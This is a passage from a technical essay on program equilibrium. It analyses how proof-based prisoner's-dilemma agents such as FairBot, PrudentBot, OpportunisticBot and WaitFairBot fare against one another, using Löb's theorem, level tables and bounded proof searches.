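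Giving FairBot a stronger proof system doesn't help. Another commenter pointed out that this system would at least have to prove that the weak system is consistent, but even that is not enough if the searches have no length limit. Suppose a FairBot with a stronger, sound system cooperated. It would have found a proof that OpportunisticBot cooperates, and PA can check any such proof, whatever axioms it uses. PA would then prove that FairBot cooperates, so the weak search would succeed and OpportunisticBot would defect. But a sound system can't prove that OpportunisticBot cooperates if it actually defects, so FairBot must defect.

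The post suggests that the weak system could be much weaker than PA, such as a form of Robinson arithmetic, which has no axiom of induction. But Robinson arithmetic can also confirm that a given proof exists, so the same argument applies.

### Short and long searches

Wei Dai's original version used PA for both searches and gave the first a shorter limit on proof length. This changes the result against FairBot. PA cannot prove that an unlimited search fails, but it can check every proof up to a given limit and so prove that a limited search fails. LaVictoire noted that this check may be exponentially longer than the limit, so the second search needs a much larger limit than the first.

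Suppose that FairBot's limit is also large enough for this check. The match then goes as follows:

1. If the short search found a proof that FairBot cooperates, OpportunisticBot would defect and exploit it. FairBot is unexploitable, so the short search fails.
2. Both programs' long searches can confirm this failure by checking all the short proofs.
3. OpportunisticBot therefore cooperates if its long search finds a proof that FairBot cooperates, which is FairBot's own rule. The Löbian circle closes and both cooperate.

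OpportunisticBot still exploits an ordinary CooperateBot, whose cooperation has a very short proof. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only to modal agents, and OpportunisticBot isn't one. It treats short and long proofs differently, whereas a box in a modal formula means only that a proof of some length exists.

A reader of *Is there only one FairBot* asked about a similar program, which defects if a proof of under 1,000 symbols shows that the result will be (D,C), and otherwise follows FairBot's rule. Without the length limit, the program is a rank-0 agent and does worse than OpportunisticBot. It defects at level 0 and then needs a proof in PA to cooperate, so it doesn't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot or with its own copies. With the limit, a FairBot with a long enough search can confirm that no such short proof exists.

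### SlowCooperateBot

The length or strength of a proof is only a rough guide to whether cooperation is conditional. LaVictoire illustrated this with SlowCooperateBot, which defects if PA+1 proves that 2 + 2 = 3 and otherwise cooperates. PA+1 is consistent, so SlowCooperateBot cooperates with everyone. But a proof of this must show that PA+1 doesn't prove 2 + 2 = 3, which takes PA+2.

The level table shows how OpportunisticBot's result depends on its second search. SlowCooperateBot defects at levels 0 and 1 and cooperates from level 2 up.

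| OpportunisticBot searches | OpportunisticBot at levels 0, 1, 2 and up | Result | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, then PA+1 | D, C, D | (D,C) | 3 |
| PA, then PA+2 | D, C, C | (C,C) | 2 |

With PA+1, OpportunisticBot finds no proof that SlowCooperateBot cooperates, so it defects and gets 3. With PA+2, it finds the proof, classifies SlowCooperateBot as a conditional cooperator and gets 2.

This was LaVictoire's main objection. He accepted that a program will sometimes run out of time before it finds a proof of mutual cooperation, because letting it search further can fix that. But he disliked a program that could have so much power that it scored less than if it had stopped sooner.

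Wei Dai thought the comparison with Masquerade was unfair because Masquerade searched as far as PA+4. He also proposed SlowFairBot, which makes a pointless search of the same kind before following FairBot's rule with a stronger search. A version for the level table defects if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 3, and otherwise cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates. When this version plays OpportunisticBot with PA and PA+1, both programs defect at level 0 and cooperate from level 1 up. SlowFairBot's cooperation depends partly on a search failing, so PA cannot prove it, and OpportunisticBot correctly treats SlowFairBot as a conditional cooperator. Wei Dai argued that Masquerade would wrongly defect against SlowFairBot. This seemed to leave Masquerade and OpportunisticBot even, though he suspected that slow opponents were a distraction.

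PrudentBot's results are the opposite of those of an OpportunisticBot that uses PA and PA+2. PrudentBot scores 3 points against SlowCooperateBot, because PA can't prove that SlowCooperateBot cooperates. A stronger first search wouldn't change this, because SlowCooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the second test. But PrudentBot and SlowFairBot defect against each other, because PA can't prove that SlowFairBot cooperates either.

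### Defect first if PA is inconsistent

A reader of LaVictoire's 2013 announcement proposed a program that takes its decision in this order:

1. If PA proves a contradiction, defect.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that both players will make the same move, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

The formula P ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □(P ↔ Q) is the one from Slepnev's second puzzle, which turned out to be FairBot's, with the added requirement that PA be consistent. Although PA is consistent, adding this requirement changes the program's move against CooperateBot from cooperation to defection.

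Step 1 prevents cooperation even though it never applies, which another reader doubted was possible. The step blocks the argument from Löb's theorem for cooperating and allows one for defecting. Suppose PA proves that the program defects against CooperateBot. Then either PA is inconsistent, and the program defects at step 1, or PA has no proof that the moves match, and the program defects at step 3. So PA proves that if the program's defection is provable, then the program defects. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program defects.

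| Opponent | The program at levels 0, 1, 2 and up | Opponent at levels 0, 1, 2 and up | Result | The program's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, D, D | C, C, C | (D,C) | 3 |
| DefectBot | D, C, D | D, D, D | (D,D) | 1 |
| FairBot | D, D, D | C, D, D | (D,D) | 1 |
| A copy of itself | D, C, C | D, C, C | (C,C) | 2 |

These are exactly OpportunisticBot's moves. The same reader proposed a second program, which cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" but doesn't prove "if I defect, the opponent cooperates". It gets the same four results. LaVictoire replied that both programs have rank 0, so FairBot must defect against them.

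Their author accepted this but asked why it counted against the new programs rather than against FairBot. If PA is consistent, the rational move against FairBot is to cooperate. If PA is inconsistent, FairBot can prove anything and so acts as a CooperateBot, which makes defecting the rational move. The new programs make the rational move in both cases. FairBot defects against them because it cannot rule out that its own system is inconsistent, in effect punishing them because they would exploit an inconsistent FairBot.

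LaVictoire found this interesting but felt strongly that a good decision theory should reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. The defence correctly explains why FairBot defects, since the inconsistent case is level 0 of the table. But the programs give up a point to do well in a case that never arises in an actual match. PrudentBot cooperates with every opponent at level 0, including CooperateBot. This doesn't lower its score, and it lets FairBot prove that PrudentBot cooperates.

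A different reader proposed a "two-tiered" FairBot. It first tests whether the opponent cooperates if and only if FairBot does, and cooperates if so. If not, it tests whether the opponent cooperates if and only if their moves match. If that second test passes, it checks whether the opponent cooperates, then makes the same move. The reader expected this version to exploit CooperateBot.

When the tiers are written with proofs and material conditionals, the second tier adds nothing. "Q if and only if P and Q match" is logically equivalent to P, so the second tier applies only when PA proves both P and Q. In that case PA also proves that they match, so the first tier already applies. Only Slepnev's formula remains, so the program is FairBot again and cooperates with CooperateBot.

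### SharkBot

The discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* produced two more candidates in 2026. Both start from Payor's condition, □(□P → Q), another form of FairBot's rule. This condition concerns what the opponent does if the program's cooperation is provable. Both programs add a condition about what the opponent does if their defection is provable, to try to cover its response to both moves without a third program.

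SharkBot uses the symbol ◇ (read "diamond"), where ◇A means that PA does not refute A. Its formula is

P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ ◇(□¬P → ¬Q).

The second half fails when PA proves both that SharkBot's defection is provable and that the opponent cooperates anyway. SharkBot's proposer was "pretty sure" that SharkBot would cooperate with itself and FairBot, and that it would exploit CooperateBot and more "stupid agents" than PrudentBot does.

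SharkBot exploits CooperateBot but gets 0 against FairBot. Against FairBot, Q is □P, so the first half becomes "if □P then □P" and always holds. The second half fails only if PA proves that SharkBot's cooperation and its defection are both provable, which would mean that PA proves its own inconsistency. PA does not prove this, so SharkBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove that SharkBot cooperates, because it would have to prove that it never proves its own inconsistency. FairBot therefore defects.

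SharkBot is exploitable because Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's only when it is the program's whole rule. The P in the condition refers to the program's actual move, which in SharkBot also depends on the second half of the rule. If we replace the first half with □Q, which is FairBot's condition, the second half can only turn cooperation into defection, so SharkBot becomes unexploitable. However, it and FairBot then defect against each other.

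Two SharkBots also defect against each other. Each defects at level 0 because the second half fails there. From level 1 up, the first half fails, because at level 0 SharkBot's cooperation is provable and its copy defects.

One participant warned that reading ◇ as "not provably not" doesn't capture the intent behind SharkBot, and that a version with limited proof lengths might work better. Another preferred SharkBot because it cooperates if it runs out of time before finishing the second half. A program that needs a proof that the opponent would punish defection before it cooperates will defect against any opponent too complicated for it to understand, and may lose a partner that way. PrudentBot has this fault too. But cooperating by default is safe only if the first half guarantees that the opponent cooperates, and SharkBot's does not.

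### The Payor-style PrudentBot

The post's author proposed putting both halves inside a single box:

P ↔ □((□P → Q) ∧ (□¬P → ¬Q)).

The program determines what the opponent would do if given a proof that the program cooperates, and what it would do if given a proof that the program defects. The program cooperates if the opponent would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

The missing consistency assumption that seemed to rule out its cooperation with FairBot affects every match. If PA proved both that the program cooperates and that it defects, the two halves together would imply both Q and ¬Q. So the two halves can both be true only if PA is consistent. A PA proof of both would therefore also prove PA's consistency, and such a proof exists only if PA is inconsistent. The program cooperates exactly when □⊥ holds, whoever the opponent is, so in actual play it always defects.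 Like DefectBot, it gets 3 points from CooperateBot and 1 from FairBot or a copy of itself.

PrudentBot solves its own version of this problem with PA+1, so the natural repair is to add the same assumption here:

P ↔ □(¬□⊥ → ((□P → Q) ∧ (□¬P → ¬Q))).

This program cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. But it cooperates with every opponent at level 0, so PA never proves that it defects, and PA+1 can prove that PA never proves this. The condition "if my defection is provable, the opponent defects" therefore holds automatically, even for CooperateBot. Only Payor's condition remains, with PA+1 in place of PA, which makes the program equivalent to a FairBot that searches in PA+1. The repair restores cooperation with FairBot but no longer exploits CooperateBot, since no rank-0 agent can do both.

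The author decided to begin with an algorithm instead of writing down modal agents directly. One part, the "quant", would search for a proof of what the opponent does after each possible move. Another part, the "manager", would cooperate only if it received a report that the opponent does whatever the program does. This plan also needs a consistency assumption, because an inconsistent system could prove any report.

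Another participant suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. The program would look for a proof that it can get mutual cooperation. After finding one, it would look for a proof that it can get (D,C), up to a limit set by the length of the first proof. If it found none, it would cooperate.

The program does the extra search so that it doesn't spare CooperateBot merely because mutual cooperation was easier to prove. The limit lets an opponent work out how far it has to search to be sure that the program won't defect after all. The participant had not checked whether the idea works. The program shares a weakness with OpportunisticBot, because it could still spare an unconditional cooperator whose cooperation is too hard to prove within the limit.

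## Willing cooperators that PrudentBot turns away

PrudentBot sometimes ends up in mutual defection with a program that would have cooperated with a different opponent, and so gets 1 point instead of 2. A programmer can reduce some of these losses by choosing stronger proof systems for PrudentBot. Others follow from exploiting CooperateBot, and no change to PrudentBot's tests can prevent them.

### When PA+1 is too weak

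FairBot reaches mutual cooperation with the program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation, but PrudentBot does not. If P is this program's cooperation and Q is its opponent's, the formula is

P ↔ □□Q.

The double-proof bot, as we can call it, is unexploitable. When it cooperates, PA proves that Q is provable. PA proves only true statements, so Q is provable and therefore true.

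Against DefectBot, Q is ⊥, so the double-proof bot cooperates exactly when □□⊥ holds. It therefore cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects from level 2 up. The statement that it defects is ¬□□⊥, the axiom that PA+2 adds to PA+1. PA+1 can't prove this statement, so the double-proof bot fails PrudentBot's second test.

| Program | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 4 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
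| PrudentBot | C | D | D |
| Double-proof bot | C | C | D |

PrudentBot defects first. The double-proof bot follows two levels later because it looks for a proof about a proof. Each gets 1 point.

A participant in the discussion of *Is there only one FairBot* related this refusal to safety, pointing out that a system can't prove a program is unexploitable if it can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot. The double-proof bot is unexploitable, but PA+1 can't rule out even the simplest way of exploiting it, which is to always defect.

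Suppose PrudentBot uses PA+2 for its second test. The test becomes □(¬□□⊥ → ¬□□⊥), which always holds, so only the first condition remains. Let B be "PrudentBot cooperates with the double-proof bot". PrudentBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the double-proof bot cooperates with it. The double-proof bot does so exactly when □□B holds, so B is equivalent to □□□B. Since □B implies □□□B, it also implies B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, and both programs cooperate.

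A FairBot whose programmer chose PA+1 instead of PA causes the same problem as the double-proof bot, which may look more contrived. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA+1 proves a contradiction, which is again □□⊥. The original PrudentBot defects against this FairBot, but a PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for the second test cooperates with it.

LaVictoire and colleagues noted that using a much higher PA+n would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe, but CooperateBot would still fail the test.

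But no choice of n admits every program of this kind. A bot with k boxes in front of Q cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 to k − 1, so proving that the bot defects requires PA+k.

| Opponent's formula | Second test in PA+1 | Second test in PA+2 | Second test in PA+100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □Q (FairBot) | passes | passes | passes |
| □□Q | fails | passes | passes |
| □ repeated 100 times, then Q | fails | fails | passes |
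| □ repeated 101 times, then Q | fails | fails | fails |

FairBot reaches mutual cooperation with all of them, because both programs cooperate at every level.

Raising n also makes it harder for other programs to prove that PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. With PA+n in the second test, PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at levels 0 to n and defects above that. It still gets 3 points, but the proof requires PA+(n+1), which matters only to opponents that search for it.

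### WaitFairBot

A stronger second test does nothing for PrudentBot when its first test fails. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Writing □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, the formula is

P ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Q).

The first half makes WaitFairBot defect at every level up to and including K. The second half is FairBot's condition with PA+K in place of PA, so at any level n above K, WaitFairBot cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K to n − 1.

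The simplest instructive case is K = 1. Results in the table list WaitFairBot's move first.

| WaitFairBot's opponent | WaitFairBot at levels 0, 1, 2 and up | Opponent at levels 0, 1, 2 and up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, D, C | C, C, C | (C,C) |
| DefectBot | D, D, D | D, D, D | (D,D) |
| FairBot | D, D, D | C, D, D | (D,D) |
| PrudentBot | D, D, D | C, D, D | (D,D) |
| A copy of itself | D, D, D | D, D, D | (D,D) |
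| FairBot using PA+2 | D, D, C | C, C, C | (C,C) |

WaitFairBot defects against DefectBot at every level, so even PA can prove that it does, and it passes PrudentBot's second test. The outcome then depends only on PrudentBot's first condition, which it shares with FairBot and which requires a proof in PA that WaitFairBot cooperates. No such proof exists, because WaitFairBot defects at level 0. FairBot would lose the same cooperation, so PrudentBot's loss here isn't a result of exploiting CooperateBot.

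A FairBot that uses PA+2 succeeds because it ignores levels 0 and 1, the two levels at which WaitFairBot always defects. WaitFairBot's proof search ignores only level 0, so it can't cooperate with a copy of itself. Wei Dai's SlowFairBot also begins by defecting, but its search ignores every level at which it is certain to defect, so two SlowFairBots cooperate.

For any K, a FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot. But no single program can do this for every K, unless it is willing to cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it had grown too long for the paper, but the level table gives a short argument:

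1. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its row against DefectBot settles, so there is some level n above which X always defects.
2. Choose K greater than n. At levels 0 to K, WaitFairBot defects against every opponent, just as DefectBot does.
3. X's move at level K depends only on what happens at lower levels, where WaitFairBot and DefectBot look the same. X therefore defects against WaitFairBot at level K.
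4. WaitFairBot cooperates above level K only with an opponent that cooperated at level K. So it defects against X at every level.

Every unexploitable program defects against DefectBot, so the result applies to every unexploitable modal agent. WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot for longer than such an agent can wait.

A programmer could still achieve mutual cooperation with the WaitFairBots that have small K by strengthening PrudentBot's first test. However, as we saw earlier, the original PrudentBot defects against a version that uses PA+1 for its first test and PA+2 for its second. The change would therefore give up cooperation with a common kind of partner to gain it with a rare one.

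### Programs that judge by the treatment of CooperateBot

Some opponents defect against PrudentBot because it exploits CooperateBot. The simplest cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so this program cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot cooperates in return. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the program defects against PrudentBot, which finds no proof of cooperation and also defects.

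The program correctly fails PrudentBot's first test because it defects against PrudentBot. It passes the second test, since it defects against DefectBot and PA+1 can prove it.

A reader of LaVictoire's 2013 announcement extended this idea into a series called pseudo tit-for-tat. Bot 0 is CooperateBot. Each later bot runs its opponent against the previous bot in the series and copies the opponent's move. FairBot cooperates with bot 0, so bot 1 cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates with bot 1, which makes bot 2 cooperate with FairBot. The same argument applies to the rest of the series.

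PrudentBot sets off the opposite chain by defecting against bot 0, which leads bot 1 to defect against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then defects against bot 1, so bot 2 defects too, and so on. PrudentBot gets 3 points from bot 0 and 1 point from every later bot.

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The name fits the series because a program that plays each bot once, in order, gets the same scores as it would by making the same moves in a repeated game against tit-for-tat. With bots 0 to 5, the scores are as follows.

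| Program | Bot 0 | Bot 1 | Bot 2 | Bot 3 | Bot 4 | Bot 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Defects against bot 0 only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Defects against bots 0, 2 and 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Defects against bot 5 only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

Readers of the announcement proposed programs like those in the third and fourth rows, and both do better than PrudentBot here. The program in the last row does best, but its programmer has to know where the series ends. If a bot 6 were present, it would defect against this program.

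The third and fourth programs each get 0 at some point, so they are exploitable. This is unavoidable. Suppose an unexploitable program defects against bot 0. Bot 1 copies that move and defects against the program, which must then defect against bot 1 to avoid exploitation. Bot 2 copies this defection, and so on. An unexploitable program that exploits CooperateBot therefore has to defect against every bot in the series, whatever tests it uses. PrudentBot could reach mutual cooperation with the double-proof bot by using a stronger proof system, but it can't do so with these opponents without becoming exploitable or losing its extra point from CooperateBot.

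The bots in the series are themselves exploitable. For example, a program can cooperate with bot 3, defect against bot 4 and get 3 points from bot 4. But a punisher doesn't need this weakness. Consider a FairBot with one further condition:

cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program, and PA also proves that the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.

This program is unexploitable because it keeps FairBot's condition. It cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copies, and it defects against DefectBot and PrudentBot. Whatever the moral case for punishing exploiters, the punishment lowers this program's score as well as PrudentBot's, since it gets only 1 point against PrudentBot while FairBot gets 2. Its programmer gains from the punishment only if the threat of it leads others to submit programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.

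### The break-even point

Suppose that a program plays one match against each of c CooperateBots and p punishers, where a punisher is any program that cooperates with FairBot but defects against PrudentBot for exploiting CooperateBot. The totals are:

- FairBot: 2c + 2p
- PrudentBot: 3c + p

PrudentBot's lead over FairBot is c − p, where c is the number of CooperateBots and p is the number of punishers, so it scores higher only if CooperateBots outnumber punishers. With ten CooperateBots and four punishers, PrudentBot scores 34 and FairBot 28. With four CooperateBots and ten punishers, PrudentBot scores 22 and FairBot still scores 28.

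Double-proof bots count against PrudentBot, as punishers do, because PrudentBot scores 1 point less than FairBot against each of them. With a stronger second test, they no longer affect the comparison. WaitFairBots don't affect it, because FairBot and PrudentBot both get 1 point from them.

The one-for-one exchange depends on the payoffs. With each CooperateBot, PrudentBot gains the difference between the payoffs for exploitation and mutual cooperation. With each punisher, it loses the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both differences are 1 point here. If exploiting a cooperator earned only 2.5 points, PrudentBot would gain half a point from each CooperateBot and need more than twice as many CooperateBots as punishers to gain overall.

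One reply to the pseudo tit-for-tat example used the same standard. Its writer was content to defect against the whole series unless the later bots were more common than CooperateBots, which the writer thought of as occurring naturally. Another participant generalized the question with a BabyBear, which can behave in any way, and a MamaBear, which cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. The number of MamaBears for each BabyBear is an empirical question that proofs about their code can't answer.

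In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, So8res applies the same reasoning to agents that maximise their payoff while taking into account how others predict them. So8res argues that such an agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it if the rock is the only other thing in the world, but cooperates with the rock if it expects 10% of its opponents to be such rocks and the other 90% to cooperate only with players that would cooperate both with them and with the rock. With the payoffs used here, FairBot would average 2 points per match against that mix of opponents, and PrudentBot would average 1.2.

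### TrollBot and the problem of arbitrary punishers

A program can punish any move, even a sensible one. TrollBot, for example, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this requirement and gets 2 points. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and each gets 1 point.

No unexploitable program can win TrollBot's cooperation, because it would have to cooperate with DefectBot, which earns 0 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. TrollBot is therefore a reason to write an exploitable program, but not a reason to prefer FairBot to PrudentBot, neither of which is exploitable. TrollBot also does badly for its own programmer, since two TrollBots defect against each other.

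Barasz and colleagues use TrollBot to illustrate a general result. If two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent, then there is a third modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. We can construct it from any opponent W that X and Y treat differently.

Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects against W. X's row against W settles on C by some level k, so PA+k proves that X cooperates with W. PA+k can't prove this about Y, because it isn't true. The third agent cooperates exactly when PA+k proves that its opponent cooperates with W. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, the third agent looks for a proof that its opponent defects against W.

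If W is CooperateBot, the construction gives the program that cooperates with FairBot and defects against PrudentBot. If W is DefectBot, it gives TrollBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot. Therefore, no modal agent can do at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues note that programs in general have the same problem, since someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except one chosen program.

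The construction can also favour PrudentBot. A program that cooperates when PA+2 proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot will cooperate with PrudentBot and defect against FairBot. It also cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's second test, and PrudentBot defects and gets 3 points. FairBot gets 1. This 2-point lead over FairBot is as large as the lead PrudentBot would get from two CooperateBots. Since programs that reward exploitation are possible too, the mere possibility of punishers is no argument against PrudentBot.

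Another reader of the 2013 announcement pointed out that no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it. UnfairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it. PA proves only what holds at every level, so UnfairBot cooperates only with programs that defect at level 0, while FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate at level 0. A modal agent makes the same move against every opponent at that level, so it can't meet both conditions. PrudentBot and FairBot both cooperate at level 0, so UnfairBot defects against them.

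Barasz and colleagues reply that one shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot "arising naturally". They expect some opponents to ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others to respond to them meaningfully, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to encounter, although they have no formal version of this argument.

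The reply is convincing for TrollBot, which requires its opponents to throw away points and gains little. It also works for the program that rewards exploiters, since that program gets 0 from PrudentBot. It is much weaker for programs that base their move on how an opponent treats CooperateBot. Bot 1 in the pseudo tit-for-tat series needs only one short simulation, which is a practical reason to submit it. The FairBot with an added condition is unexploitable, cooperates with its own copies and loses only 1 point to each PrudentBot it meets. A programmer who wanted to discourage exploitation could reasonably choose it.

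### JustBot, a bot that PrudentBot spares

PrudentBot can also make the opposite mistake and cooperate with an opponent it could have exploited. One such opponent is JustBot, the program described earlier that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot.

JustBot cooperates with an opponent Z exactly when PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two programs make the same move against every opponent. Unlike FairBot, JustBot bases its move on how Z treats a program other than itself.

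This makes JustBot exploitable. Barasz and colleagues describe a program that cooperates only if its opponent's source code is that of the particular FairBot JustBot refers to. PA can prove that this program cooperates with that FairBot, so JustBot cooperates, the program defects, and JustBot gets 0.

No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way, because a modal agent has to treat JustBot and FairBot alike. If it defects against JustBot, it also defects against FairBot, and JustBot then defects against it. PrudentBot and its variants with stronger proof systems therefore can't exploit JustBot while remaining modal agents.

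A slight change to JustBot lets PrudentBot exploit it. The new version cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Against DefectBot, it cooperates exactly when □□⊥ holds, as the double-proof bot does. It therefore fails the original PrudentBot's second test, and PrudentBot defects. But PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so the new JustBot cooperates, and PrudentBot gets 3 points. A PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for the second test cooperates with the new JustBot and gets only 2. The stronger test is just as safe, but PrudentBot can lose a point by cooperating with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway.

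## Versions that can run: limited proof searches and random cooperation

The PrudentBot of the theorems can't run on a computer, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, a post on Critch's website, concludes that a real program must look for a proof up to some fixed length and act without one if it finds none. Another kind of program runs its opponent's code instead of searching for proofs, and sometimes cooperates at random so that two such programs don't keep simulating each other forever.

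### FairBot with a length limit

The limit on proof length can change a program's move. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* gives the example of a reversed FairBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. If it considers only proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't find the proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A FairBot with a limit of 10 characters would exploit CooperateBot by accident, because it couldn't prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

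Two FairBots cooperate when both have large enough limits. Most people don't expect this. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) had already proved cooperation with a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves, for every large k, that a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then PA proves the statement for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, the statement is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". The two limits can also differ, as long as both are large enough.

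Nobody has worked out how large the proof-search limits must be for the programs to cooperate. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, then tabulating the smallest limit k at which the two programs cooperate.

Running time is a separate difficulty, because a program that tries every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both FairBots happened to try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

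### PrudentBot's second search

Critch, Dennis and Russell ask in their Open Problem 9, "Does a computationally bounded version of PrudentBot exist?" They thought existing methods might easily produce one, but that the attempt might require new theory, such as a provability logic that tracks proof lengths.

Let k be the limit on PrudentBot's search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and m the limit on its search for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Whatever the limits, PrudentBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. It still defects against CooperateBot, because no proof of any length shows that CooperateBot defects. If the limits are too small, the only harm is that PrudentBot defects against some opponents it would otherwise cooperate with.

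The limit m is harder to choose. Suppose the opponent is a FairBot with limit k. It defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof of up to k characters that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot has to prove that this search fails, and that proof may be much longer than k characters.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program to show that a proof search of length k can fail without having a proof of that failure within the same length. The program looks for a proof of up to k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, so it defects. If every failed search had a short enough proof of its failure, the program would find a proof that it defects and would therefore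 cooperate, which is a contradiction.

In FairBot's case, PrudentBot has to prove roughly that PA has no proof of a contradiction in k characters or fewer. As with OpportunisticBot's short search, PA can prove this by checking every candidate, but that proof is exponentially long. Even with an alphabet of two symbols and k = 100, there are more than 10³⁰ candidates. Shorter proofs may exist. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length must be at least some fixed power of k, but whether a length of about k is enough is an open question. Depending on the answer, a PrudentBot that used the same limit for both searches may or may not cooperate with FairBot.

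One safe choice is to make m exponentially larger than k. FairBot then needs a short proof that PrudentBot's long search succeeds. PA can supply one without writing out the long proof, by considering two cases:

1. If there is no proof of up to k characters that DefectBot cooperates, then checking every candidate gives a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This proof fits within m.
2. If there is such a proof, PA contains a short contradiction, because it also proves that DefectBot defects. Everything then has a short proof, including the statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

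PrudentBot's second search succeeds in both cases, so PA doesn't have to prove its own consistency. That leaves only the first condition, and by the bounded form of Löb's theorem both programs cooperate once k is large enough. Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate for the same reason.

This version would be extremely slow, because a brute-force search takes time exponential in m, which is itself exponential in k. It would also reject any FairBot whose own limit was large enough, because proving that the FairBot's search fails would take more than m characters.

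Duclaux and colleagues write that with limited searches there is no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget". This holds in their framework, where every program uses the same proof system. But a programmer could also limit the length of the second search and run it in PA+1. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot's search fails in a few lines, plus the digits needed to write FairBot's limit (ten digits for a limit of a billion). PA can check this short proof directly, so m no longer needs to be exponentially large.

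### Cooperating at random

Even with better search methods, proofs may be hard to find for many real programs. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld wondered which programs one could really prove things about in practice. His ε-grounded FairBot needs no proofs. It makes its move as follows:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
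2. Otherwise, run the opponent's code against this program and copy the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. The chain stops with probability ε at each step, so it almost certainly stops eventually. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

A smaller ε requires more computation. With ε = 0.1, a player's chain contains 10 program runs on average, and with ε = 0.01 it contains 100. Filan found this wasteful compared with a proof by Löb's theorem, which doesn't get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the repeated calls.

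The ε-grounded FairBot scores lower against DefectBot as ε grows, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, it averages 0.9 points and DefectBot averages 1.2. This FairBot is therefore exploitable in the strict sense, although only occasionally. DefectBot's average is 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation as long as ε is below ½.

The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. One could add a rule to defect against any opponent that never reads the other program's code, but the rule would not apply to a CooperateBot that read the code and ignored it. Oesterheld regarded additions of this kind as tricks.

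A programmer might try to build PrudentBot's test out of simulations instead. Before copying the opponent's move, the program would run the opponent against DefectBot and defect if it cooperated. This can't start a new regress, because DefectBot doesn't simulate anyone. But the program itself cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so its copies sometimes fail the test. If c is the probability that it cooperates with a copy, then

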